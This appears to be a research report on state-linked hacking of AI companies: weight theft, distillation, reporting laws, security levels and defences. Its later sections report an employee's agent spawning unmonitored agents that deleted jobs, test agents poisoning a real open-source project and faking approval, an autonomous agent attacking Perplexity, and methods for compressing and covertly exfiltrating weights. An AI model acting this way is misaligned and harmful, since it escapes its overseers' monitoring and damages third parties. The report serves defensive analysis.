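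State-linked hackers who want information have good reasons to avoid detection. The BRICKSTORM hackers went undetected for more than a year on average, and that average leaves out any intrusions that nobody has found yet. When North Korean groups steal cryptocurrency, the owner soon notices that the money is gone. This may be one reason North Korea appears so often in the public record and Russia so seldom.

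### The missing evidence of stolen weights

No theft of a leading company's complete model seems to have become public since December 2025, when the International AI Safety Report reported no confirmed case. The closest is Fireworks's first breach, which the company says "impacted" "incomplete models". Fireworks may have meant models that customers had not finished training, or only some of the files that make up a model, and "impacted" does not necessarily mean copied. If the intruders copied partly trained weights, criminals have already stolen some from an AI company's customers. But much of Fireworks's business is running models whose weights are free to download, so what they got may have been a modified version of a public model.

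Some people infer from the lack of known cases that thefts of model weights are rare. A leading model's weights make a very large file, which is harder to move unnoticed than a password, and the companies that own the best models have security teams watching for such theft. Governments also have easier options, such as downloading a free model or training an imitation on a better model's answers. A criminal who stole a famous model would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom, and either could expose the theft.

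Others infer that victims don't notice, or don't tell anyone. The three providers in the Dragos study are direct evidence that AI companies can have intruders for months without realising it. OpenAI, whose security is presumably much better than a start-up's, learned of the SweetSpecter emails from a tip. Owners also can't see a copied model being used if the thief runs it on a private network. Nvidia's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* argues that owners need to be able to detect theft as well as prevent it, and suggests planting canaries in the model files. This could catch a careless thief, but a canary has to send its owner a signal, which a state could prevent by opening the file on a computer with no internet connection.

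Victims who do notice an intrusion may not disclose it. OpenRouter says that not all the affected providers have posted publicly, and lists notices from only three. Mercor has confirmed an incident but not what it lost. Laws on reporting breaches mostly protect personal information, so a start-up that loses only its own weights or code may not have to tell the public. It may also be about to raise money, and news that someone has copied its product would probably worry investors.

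The best-known example of this silence is a breach at OpenAI in early 2023, when a hacker got into an internal online forum where employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but the public found out only in July 2024, from The New York Times. According to the newspaper, executives did not announce the breach because the hacker had not taken information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI.

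This case partly supports both sides. A leading AI company kept a theft of technical information secret for more than a year, apparently without breaking any rule. But the secret got out because many people knew it and some of them talked to a reporter. If a large company noticed a theft of its weights, the news might get out the same way, but a theft nobody noticed would not come out this way. A leak is also less likely at a ten-person company, where fewer people could talk and fewer reporters are asking.

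Unless thefts of leading models are very unlikely to be exposed, the lack of a public case is decent evidence against dozens of thefts from the leading companies, and much weaker evidence against a few. Suppose each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stayed secret would be about 4 per cent if there had been thirty thefts, and 59 per cent if there had been five. The one in ten figure is invented, and if the chance of exposure were one in two, even five thefts would almost certainly have produced a public case.

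The same reasoning is less reassuring for start-ups. There are far more of them, they keep fewer logs, and a theft from one would be less newsworthy, so any particular theft is probably much less likely to become public. States could have stolen weights or training code from dozens of small companies without anyone else knowing. There is no evidence that this has happened, but so few people are looking that there might be none even if it had.

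## What have governments warned, and whom do their rules cover?

The US government's most detailed public warning about the copying of American AI is about copying through customer accounts rather than break-ins. Several governments advise small technology companies on how to keep state hackers out, but the advice is voluntary. Three American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents, but the laws cover only developers of very large models. Those developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights only if it led to serious harm.

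### The distillation advisory

The main official account of distillation is a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI released on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens of text from American models since at least late 2024 and training their own models on that text.

According to the agencies, the companies reached the models both directly and through cloud providers and services that pass requests on to many developers. They also used grey-market resellers, called "transfer stations", that get around American developers' regional restrictions and make requests hard to trace. Some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a developer blocked one route, their software switched to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier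 AI Models* (2026) adds that DeepSeek got models to write out their reasoning step by step, which teaches a student model the method as well as the answers.

The agencies use "unauthorized access" to mean access that broke the American developers' terms of use. They don't allege phishing, malware or stolen weights in their summary or in their accusations against each company. The techniques SecureWorld lists are ways to obtain accounts and to get more out of a model than its developer allows. The advisory is therefore not evidence either way about whether Chinese hackers have broken into AI companies.

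Press reports have sometimes blurred this distinction. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a similar accusation in a White House memo. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memo as describing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. But the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract models, which sounds like hacking.

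The agencies write that the six companies likely acted "with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean the government asked them to act. SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes a little further and describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by Beijing. On either description, the six companies would not count as state-linked groups without more evidence.

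Some details look careless. The agencies list twelve American models from which DeepSeek supposedly took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after R1. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, and it names one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana.

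These slips barely weaken the main accusation, which American developers had already made based on their own records. Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each complained of distillation in February 2026. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 per account, which a keen programmer might also reach, so a single account might not look unusual. But the developers have a commercial interest in keeping Chinese rivals out, and outsiders can't check their records.

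The agencies ask American AI companies to watch for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately reach their maximum usage; to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers; and to share what they learn with other developers, cloud providers and resellers. SecureWorld points out that developers could mistake an honest heavy user for a copier, and that the agencies don't specify who would organise the sharing. Lawfare's commentators doubted that the White House's April plan would worry Chinese laboratories. Kratsios was more hopeful, arguing that the abilities of distilled models might not last as developers got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

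Very little of this helps a small company protect itself. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026), a notice for water utilities, says the measures are mainly for companies that provide AI models. The measures could even cause trouble for the roof-counting company. After a hurricane, it might open an account with a large AI developer and send 50,000 photographs in a day. A developer following the agencies' advice could mistake this for distillation and give the company worse answers without telling it.

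### Advice for small technology companies

The official advice that best fits a start-up comes from Secure Innovation, a campaign by the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It began in October 2023 with five principles, under which a company should know the threats and secure its business environment, products, partnerships and growth. In *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5, lists AI among the technologies that states are competing to lead. MI5's *Five Eyes launch drive to secure innovation* describes the British guidance as practical steps to help small and medium-sized businesses protect themselves against other states, criminals and competitors.

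A year later the partners extended the campaign to all five countries, as NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups* (2024) announced. New Zealand's version, NZSIS's *Secure Innovation*, explains that each country wrote its own guidance from the shared principles. The American version, also called *Secure Innovation*, is from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which has the same initials as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

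Ken McCallum, then head of MI5, said that adversaries "like China" were "working hard to steal the intellectual property" of innovative start-ups, according to Quinn's report for the news site DIGIT. He was speaking about technology start-ups in general, not AI companies, and outsiders can't check the intelligence behind his judgement.

The American guide tells small companies that "it is not possible to protect everything against every threat" and advises them to set priorities, according to MeriTalk. The roof-counting company, for example, might put protecting its training data and cloud keys ahead of protecting the downloaded model it started from.

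Britain also offers part-funded security reviews to up to 500 early-stage technology organisations, according to NPSA and NCSC's *Secure Innovation* page as of July 2026. Earlier, Defence Industry Europe's *Five Eyes alliance launches ‘Secure Innovation’ campaign to protect tech startups* reported that more than 500 companies had adopted the British measures. Neither figure shows whether those companies suffered fewer break-ins.

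NPSA's *Secure Innovation investors booklet* suggests security questions for early-stage investors to ask before and after they invest. This may work better than guidance written for founders, because a founder can easily put off reading a government guide but not answering a prospective investor's questions.

Some official guidance deals specifically with AI. In April 2024 the NSA and partner agencies from the other Five Eyes countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else. It recommends extra protection for model weights, among other measures. In May 2025 American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies published *AI Data Security*, which covers tampering with the data that AI systems learn from. Both guides are more technical than Secure Innovation and would be easier to follow for a company with security staff.

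A narrow alert can be more useful to a ten-person company than general advice. When Singapore's cyber security agency warned that attackers were exploiting Langflow, users could check their version and update it the same day. The American and Canadian agencies' BRICKSTORM advisory was also specific but mainly concerned systems few start-ups run. China's warning about Nvidia's H20 chips was much vaguer, so a Chinese start-up that already owned the chips would have had little guidance on what to do.

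### What the state laws make AI developers report

California passed the first of the three state laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six calculations per weight for each token of training text. A model with seven billion weights trained on two trillion tokens would therefore take about 8 × 10²² calculations, roughly 1/1,200 of the threshold. The roof-counting company could also adapt someone else's very large model without becoming a frontier developer, because the definition seems to count only the computing that a company itself uses.

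A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", but only large ones can be fined under the law, up to $1 million per violation. A well-funded start-up with revenue below the threshold could therefore be required to report an incident but face no fine for failing to do so.

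Large developers must publish a description of how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. But theft of those weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The definition separately covers harm from a "catastrophic risk". One example is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, excluding any fall in the value of the developer's shares.

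A foreign government could therefore copy all the weights of the best model in California, and this law would not require the developer to report the theft to California unless it led to harm of this kind. None of the intrusions at AI companies described so far is publicly known to have caused such harm.

The part of California's law that protects whistle-blowers uses a wider definition, which covers the theft of any general-purpose model's weights if the theft causes "damage to, or loss of, property". The definition helps to determine which employees of frontier developers are protected, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report a theft.

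The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have gone further. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, developers would have had to report theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. An earlier draft published by the New York State Senate set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

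Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after lawmakers committed to amending it. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text required less of developers and that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the original text and adopted California's wording on stolen weights. It also lowered the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, again only for large developers. Andrews does not report why the wording on weights changed.

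Illinois passed the third law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It uses the same thresholds and the same wording on weights. From 2028, large developers must also pay for an annual independent audit that covers their published plans for protecting weights.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
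| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Mostly from 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | The same | The same |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
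| First anonymised summary due | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The states' deadlines start at different points. California counts from the discovery of an incident. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, and Illinois has a similar rule. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the 72-hour limit as considerably shorter than California's. The difference matters little for stolen weights, since most thefts would not be reportable in any of the three states.

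The public won't see the individual reports, because all three laws exempt them from public-records requests. The states will produce anonymized yearly summaries, but these will leave out thefts that developers didn't have to report, so readers will learn little from them about how often state-linked hackers get into AI companies.

### Which other rules can reach a start-up?

*New York's RAISE Act*, published by Mondaq, concludes that the law probably doesn't cover start-ups and early-stage companies. A hacked start-up may still have duties under more general rules, depending on what the hackers took and whom it works for.

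Every American state has a law on breaches of personal data, which typically applies when someone obtains a name together with something sensitive, such as a Social Security or bank account number. The roof-counting company would probably have to notify its employees if hackers copied its payroll, but probably not if they took only its weights, source code and cloud keys. A list of insured addresses with no names might not trigger these laws either, although European data protection law defines personal data more broadly.

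Securities rules mostly affect publicly traded companies. Rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require them to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A privately owned start-up has no such duty, but it could commit fraud by telling new investors that it had never been breached when it knew it had.

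Defence work can bring much stricter duties. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts gives contractors 72 hours from discovery to report cyber incidents that affect certain sensitive military information or the systems that hold it. Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors who handle that information. If the roof-counting company sold its vehicle-finding model to the Pentagon on these terms, it might have to report a break-in that it could have kept quiet about before the sale. The report would go to the Pentagon, so other AI companies might not hear about it.

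Private contracts can fill some of the gap. An insurer or a large AI developer can require its suppliers to report break-ins to it, even if the law doesn't. A company of ten people may have little choice but to sign such a contract.

### Should more AI companies have to report?

California's legislators included arguments for and against regulating smaller companies in the same law. They wrote that prompt reporting is essential for authorities to learn of emerging risks, and that smaller companies' models might one day be dangerous enough to need further legislation. But they also wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Their concern was with dangerous models rather than the theft of ordinary ones by spies.

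The main argument for a wider reporting duty is that the public record is poor, partly because victims can usually stay silent. Prompt reports could also protect other companies, because when hackers poison a package or break into an inference provider, the first victim to notice may do so a few hours before thousands of others.

A new reporting duty would take up a larger share of a small company's resources than a large one's. At the roof-counting company, the engineer who could write the report is also the one trying to get the intruders out. The first report might not be much use either, since a victim can take weeks to learn what it lost, as Fireworks AI did. If the duty were so broad that everyone who downloaded the poisoned LiteLLM package had to file a report, officials could receive thousands about the same attack in a week. The officials' files would also become a target for the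 hackers, who have recently got into CIA and FBI systems.

A practical rule would require a company to file a short, confidential notice when it confirms that someone has taken its weights, its source code or credentials for its customers' systems. A duty to report only state-linked attacks would not work, because a small company cannot tell who attacked it. New York's original wording shows that legislators can make theft itself reportable, even if it has not caused an injury. They could also exempt start-ups from fines, as California already does for frontier developers with less revenue.

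This would probably be worth the trouble for companies that hold many customers' data or do military work. The case is weaker for a company whose main asset is a lightly modified free model. Even a well-designed duty would miss intrusions that victims don't notice, like those in the Dragos study.

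## How large is the security gap between leading labs and early-stage firms?

Leading AI developers publish some of what they do to protect model weights, partly because laws like California's require it. Start-ups normally don't, which makes the two groups hard to compare. A common yardstick is a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND interviewed about 30 people, including government security specialists and staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights.

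### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts hacking operations into five classes by skill and resources, and each security level (SL) corresponds to one class. The experts estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. If a class had a realistic chance, the researchers put a defence against that method into the matching level. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

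| Level | Attacks it should probably stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who try everyone at random | Multifactor authentication; fairly regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews; qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Famous criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
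| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; confidential computing; four layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

The classes describe operations rather than countries, and a state can run cheap operations as well as expensive ones. SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI, which used an old trojan and a free email account, didn't need the resources of an attack that SL4 is supposed to withstand. But the institutions in the SL4 class can mount SL4-level operations more than 100 times a year, so they don't have to save them for the most famous targets.

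RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at a detailed standard for that level. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The scale is therefore most reliable at the lower levels, which matter most to a small company.

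### What leading labs promise

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the company would meet its current security standard, ASL-3, if it was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal model weights. That month Anthropic also changed a footnote, which reduced the insider threats the standard covers. The standard had previously not required protection against "highly sophisticated" employees working for a state, and the change extended this exclusion to any employee whom a state had compromised and to sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic then applied the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

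Anthropic gave a similar account in a risk report in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Its protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several new zero-days. Anthropic added that no leading developer, including itself, could yet stop such attackers.

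It isn't clear whether the exclusion applies to state-linked groups that use ordinary methods. The protections might well stop hackers who send an engineer a fake job offer, since criminal gangs do much the same. The exclusion matters more for groups like the one behind BRICKSTORM, which has used at least one zero-day.

The risk report lists ten controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, anyone with a powerful cloud account must log in again every hour, and there are limits on how fast data can leave. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version and did not identify which six.

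Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry-wide security at roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic itself commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for these models. It says it can't commit to the stricter measures alone because a careful developer that paused to implement them might fall behind less careful ones.

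The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises this division in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, a developer that does less is presumably not doing enough. Anthropic's argument is a reason not to pause, but it doesn't make a stolen model less dangerous. The argument would be more convincing if thieves could easily steal an equally capable model from a rival, because better security at Anthropic would then achieve little.

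Anthropic has also set public goals, which it distinguishes from hard commitments. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had done less on the physical security these environments would need. It says it can't guarantee a particular level of protection against future attackers.

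Outsiders have trouble checking AI companies' security. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that labs don't publicly state their actual security levels. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a trust with oversight of Anthropic could demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so.

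*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve a lot by copying one another. But the criteria cover much more than security, and the scores measure written commitments, which may be stronger or weaker than a company's actual protection of its weights.

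### What is known about start-ups

A proper comparison would need data on how many AI start-ups employ a security specialist, how much they spend on security, whether an outside auditor has certified them, and whether they require a second factor for every login. The assessment by Stelling and colleagues doesn't provide these data because it covers only leading developers that have published safety policies.

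Figures for businesses in general are a poor substitute for data on AI start-ups. In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, about 40 per cent of businesses required two-factor login. Most British businesses are small, but the survey includes builders and restaurants and has no separate figure for AI companies. AI start-ups probably do better than the average business, because a start-up whose engineers already log in through Google or Microsoft can turn on two-factor login quite easily.

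When asking the experts for estimates, RAND's researchers assumed that an average technology company had SL1 security. They didn't measure this, but it is a reasonable guess for a careful start-up. The roof-counting company could achieve much of SL1 by changing settings in products it already pays for.

SL2 would be much harder. It requires qualified security staff to be available at all times, and keeping one person on shift around the clock takes more than four full-time employees. That is nearly half the company's staff, so the company would have to pay an outside firm or put someone on call. It would also need outside reviews, a scheme for reporting flaws, and a budget for dealing with intrusions. Gekker and colleagues observe that cost and a lack of organisational capacity can delay security measures even when a solution exists.

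Anthropic's ASL-3 resembles SL3 but covers fewer insiders. As a rough guess, a leading lab aims for something like SL3, while a careful start-up reaches SL1 and a careless one doesn't. Such a gap would matter a great deal against a criminal gang or a state-linked group using ordinary tools, but much less against a leading state's top-priority operation, which neither kind of firm could reliably stop.

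### Why a small model is easier to steal

A model's size affects how well a company can protect it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, and one with 8 billion takes up 16 gigabytes. A thief using all of a one-gigabit-per-second connection would need about 4.4 hours to copy the large model and about two minutes to copy the small one.

A lab can therefore gain time by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold its weights. The table shows the effect of a hypothetical limit of 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of the original speed.

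| | Trillion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Full one-gigabit connection | 4.4 hours | 2 minutes |
| Limited to 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 3.6 hours |
| Same limit, after 16-fold compression | 28 hours | 13 minutes |

Without compression, the limit gives the lab more than two weeks to notice a theft. The small company has an afternoon, and a theft that starts after everyone has gone home would finish before morning.

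To gain 18.5 days as well, the small company would have to set its limit 125 times lower, at 80 kilobits per second. A service that returns only short text answers might still work at that speed. But the roof-counting company returns marked-up photographs, and a single 5-megabyte picture would take more than eight minutes to send.

RAND's experts disagreed about such limits even for large models. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would do little to stop theft and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

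The limits also don't protect assets that are small, such as cloud keys and a start-up's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation or from a glance at a screen.

### How compression helps a thief

The last row of the table depends on *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by a factor of four at most, because the compressed model still has to work quickly. A thief can compress a model much further and repair it after the theft.

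The researchers divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. To recover the model, they rebuilt the approximate weights and trained the result on about a billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01 per cent of the amount used to train the original. A model that started from random weights did no better than chance after the same training, so the compressed file must have preserved most of what the original had learned.

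One paper reports 16-fold compression of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with almost no loss of ability. The compressed version used 1.15 bits per weight and lost 1.6 per cent on a standard test of knowledge. If the original used 16 bits per weight, the compression is closer to 14-fold, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 1.52 bits per weight, scored 48.5 per cent on the same test, compared with roughly 70 per cent for the original. It had received much less repair training, only 50 million tokens, which may explain part of the drop. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the researchers suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible, based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, but they did not test whether the recovered model still worked well. Nobody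 has publicly shown that a thief could do this to a trillion-parameter model.

Brown and colleagues also estimated that compression would cut the time needed to steal a model's weights from a leading lab from months to days. In their scenario, the hackers already control a server that runs the model. The lab inspects all outgoing traffic, so the hackers hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to customer accounts they have created. The number of days this takes is the size of the compressed model divided by the amount of data they can hide each day.

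A shorter theft is also less likely to be noticed. If a lab has an illustrative 2 per cent chance of discovering the hackers on any given day, they have about a 13 per cent chance of going unnoticed for 100 days. If 16-fold compression cuts the theft to just over six days, that chance rises to about 88 per cent. Compressing a very large model on the victim's own machines might attract attention, but a limit on outgoing data still gives a lab much less time to detect a theft than the size of its model suggests.

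### Are start-ups the weak point?

Start-ups may seem like the weak point in AI security because their few staff have broad access and use the same tools as everyone else. Hackers who can't get into a lab directly might also try a small supplier that has access to it.

But leading labs have more to steal and far more people and systems to defend, and hackers do attack them. If each employee has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling for a phishing message, the chance that at least one will is about 10 per cent at a company of ten and almost 100 per cent at a company of 5,000. Microsoft employs many security specialists, yet Russian hackers got into its email through an old test account.

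The August risk report describes two incidents at Anthropic. In one, ai.rud.is reports, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 and obtained an API key. The key gave access to models including Mythos Preview, which the contractors could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had accessed model weights or customer data.

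In the other incident, an employee's AI agent ran on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. It started other agents outside Anthropic's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company discovered these agents only because of the damage. A ten-person company would probably have even less monitoring, but also fewer places for an agent to go unnoticed.

Start-ups can also rely on a large cloud provider for some of their security. RAND notes that organisations gain many protections just by using modern platforms, and advises those with small security budgets to use existing products instead of building their own. But the provider can do little about a thief who logs in with an engineer's key, because the login looks genuine.

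The claim that start-ups are the weak point combines how likely hackers are to get in with how much they can reach once inside. Hackers are probably more likely to find a way into a large lab, because it has so many possible entry points, but they are more likely to get everything once inside a start-up, where one laptop may hold all the access keys.

Less evidence supports the idea that states regularly use AI start-ups to reach labs. The best-documented indirect routes to labs ran through other kinds of supplier, such as the volunteer-maintained package Axios and the much larger company Mercor. A small AI company with a login to a lab's systems could also provide a route, but most start-ups are labs' customers and have no such login.

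### Does automation make small firms worth attacking?

A small company's best protection may once have been that states had better uses for their skilled hackers' limited time. RAND pointed out in 2024 that a state pays most of the cost of an attack in advance, when it develops its tools, so attacking each additional victim costs comparatively little. AI can reduce that remaining cost.

Suppose an attack by hand costs $10,000 in labour and succeeds one time in twenty. It makes sense only if the average victim is worth more than $200,000 to the hackers. If an AI agent can run the attack for $100 with the same success rate, that threshold falls to $2,000, and a working cloud key could easily be worth that.

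In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* (2025) emphasises that the group could attack several targets at the same time. If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual work, the same team could in principle attack five to ten times as many organisations.

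Anthropic described the group's targets as large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group apparently used the labour it saved to attack more organisations of the kind that states already wanted to get into, rather than small ones.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI now helps attackers at every stage, not just in finding flaws, and lets them work faster and more widely with fewer resources. Anthropic mainly sees how people use its own models, so it can't measure how much AI has changed hacking as a whole.

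In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute saw agents attempt some of this without instructions to attack anyone real. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times, with internet access and without the normal safeguards. In ten of the runs, according to ai.rud.is, agents acted against real targets. One agent picked the wrong open-source project and tried to poison it by hiding malicious code in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to make it look as if someone had approved the fix. The hackers behind the Axios attack spent two weeks deceiving one maintainer, and an agent could try a cruder version of that deception on thousands of maintainers.

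The clearest case at an AI company is an attack on Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and is much larger than an early-stage firm. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent about two weeks in late October and early November trying to steal credentials. The agent used more than 40 disposable accounts, signing up for another when it reached the limit on one, so no single account revealed the whole attack. It also used about 290 proxies to disguise where its requests came from.

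The agent guessed 28,000 addresses where Perplexity's software might accept requests and looked for 3,681 files that might contain passwords. It also tried to trick Perplexity's link-reading feature into fetching cloud credentials from the company's internal network. It disguised the internal address in several ways, including with a link that looked harmless when first checked and then led somewhere else. This failed because Perplexity checked the address again as it connected.

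The hackers wanted credentials to use two of the newest AI models through Amazon's cloud, presumably at someone else's expense. Perplexity said they didn't reach its internal services, secrets or customers' private data. But investigators found a server the hackers had left exposed, with files on attacks against two other companies. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent stole secrets from both.

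Nobody has publicly named the two companies or tied the attack to a state. The agent ran on Cairn, the tool that China-linked hackers used against MONAI Label, but anyone can download Cairn for free. The case is good evidence that automated attacks on several companies at once are practical, but only weak evidence about whom states choose to attack. If the two companies were small, the case would also support the idea that automation makes small firms worth attacking.

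A state that wants information must also decide whether a start-up's files are worth reading, although AI can help with that too, and every extra attack adds to the risk of discovery. Automated attacks can also be very noisy. The agent sent Perplexity about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity's AI agent platform raised the alarm, but at the roof-counting company the only sign might have been a slow website.

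## Which defences would have stopped the documented attacks?

Free or cheap measures could have stopped many of the documented attacks, but no single measure works against every route of attack. Passkeys, for example, defeat fake login pages but don't stop malware in an attachment. Most of the evidence comes from working out where a measure would have interrupted a known attack. Some incident reports are useful, but controlled trials are rare, and the one trial on the Mastra attack comes from a company that sells the product it tested.

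### Fake login pages and malicious files

Proofpoint recommended passkeys against TA419's fake Microsoft login window. A passkey is a pair of linked keys. The private key stays on the owner's phone or laptop, or on a small USB device called a hardware key. The website gets the public key, which can check a signature but can't make one. Logging in takes four steps:

1. The website sends the browser a new random number.
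2. The browser checks which site it has actually loaded and looks for a passkey that belongs to that site.
3. After a touch, fingerprint or PIN, the device signs a message that includes the random number and the site's address.
4. The website checks the signature.

A passkey would have stopped TA419's page. The hackers could draw a convincing address bar, but the browser checks the site's actual address and would have found no Microsoft passkey for it. Forwarding Microsoft's random number wouldn't have helped, because any signature would have contained the wrong address. Logging in with a passkey also involves no code that the victim could type into the wrong page.

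A 2022 attack on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is good evidence that hardware keys protect against phishing. Criminals sent its employees text messages that linked to a fake login page, and three employees entered their passwords. The criminals still couldn't log in, because Cloudflare required hardware keys. At about the same time, hackers used similar messages to get into the communications company Twilio.

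Passkeys protect an account much less if it also accepts a password and a code, because a fake page can claim that passkeys aren't working and ask for the password and code instead. A company therefore has to switch off these weaker methods too.

A passkey would not have stopped the zip archive that SweetSpecter sent to OpenAI, because a trojan runs on a computer whose owner has already logged in and can steal the session cookies or use the open account. Mail filters help, but they can miss a new file. A small company can open strangers' files and run recruiters' coding tests on a spare computer that holds no keys. Joining video calls through the browser avoids the kind of fake update that tricked the maintainer of Axios.

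### Testing the defences against the Mastra attack

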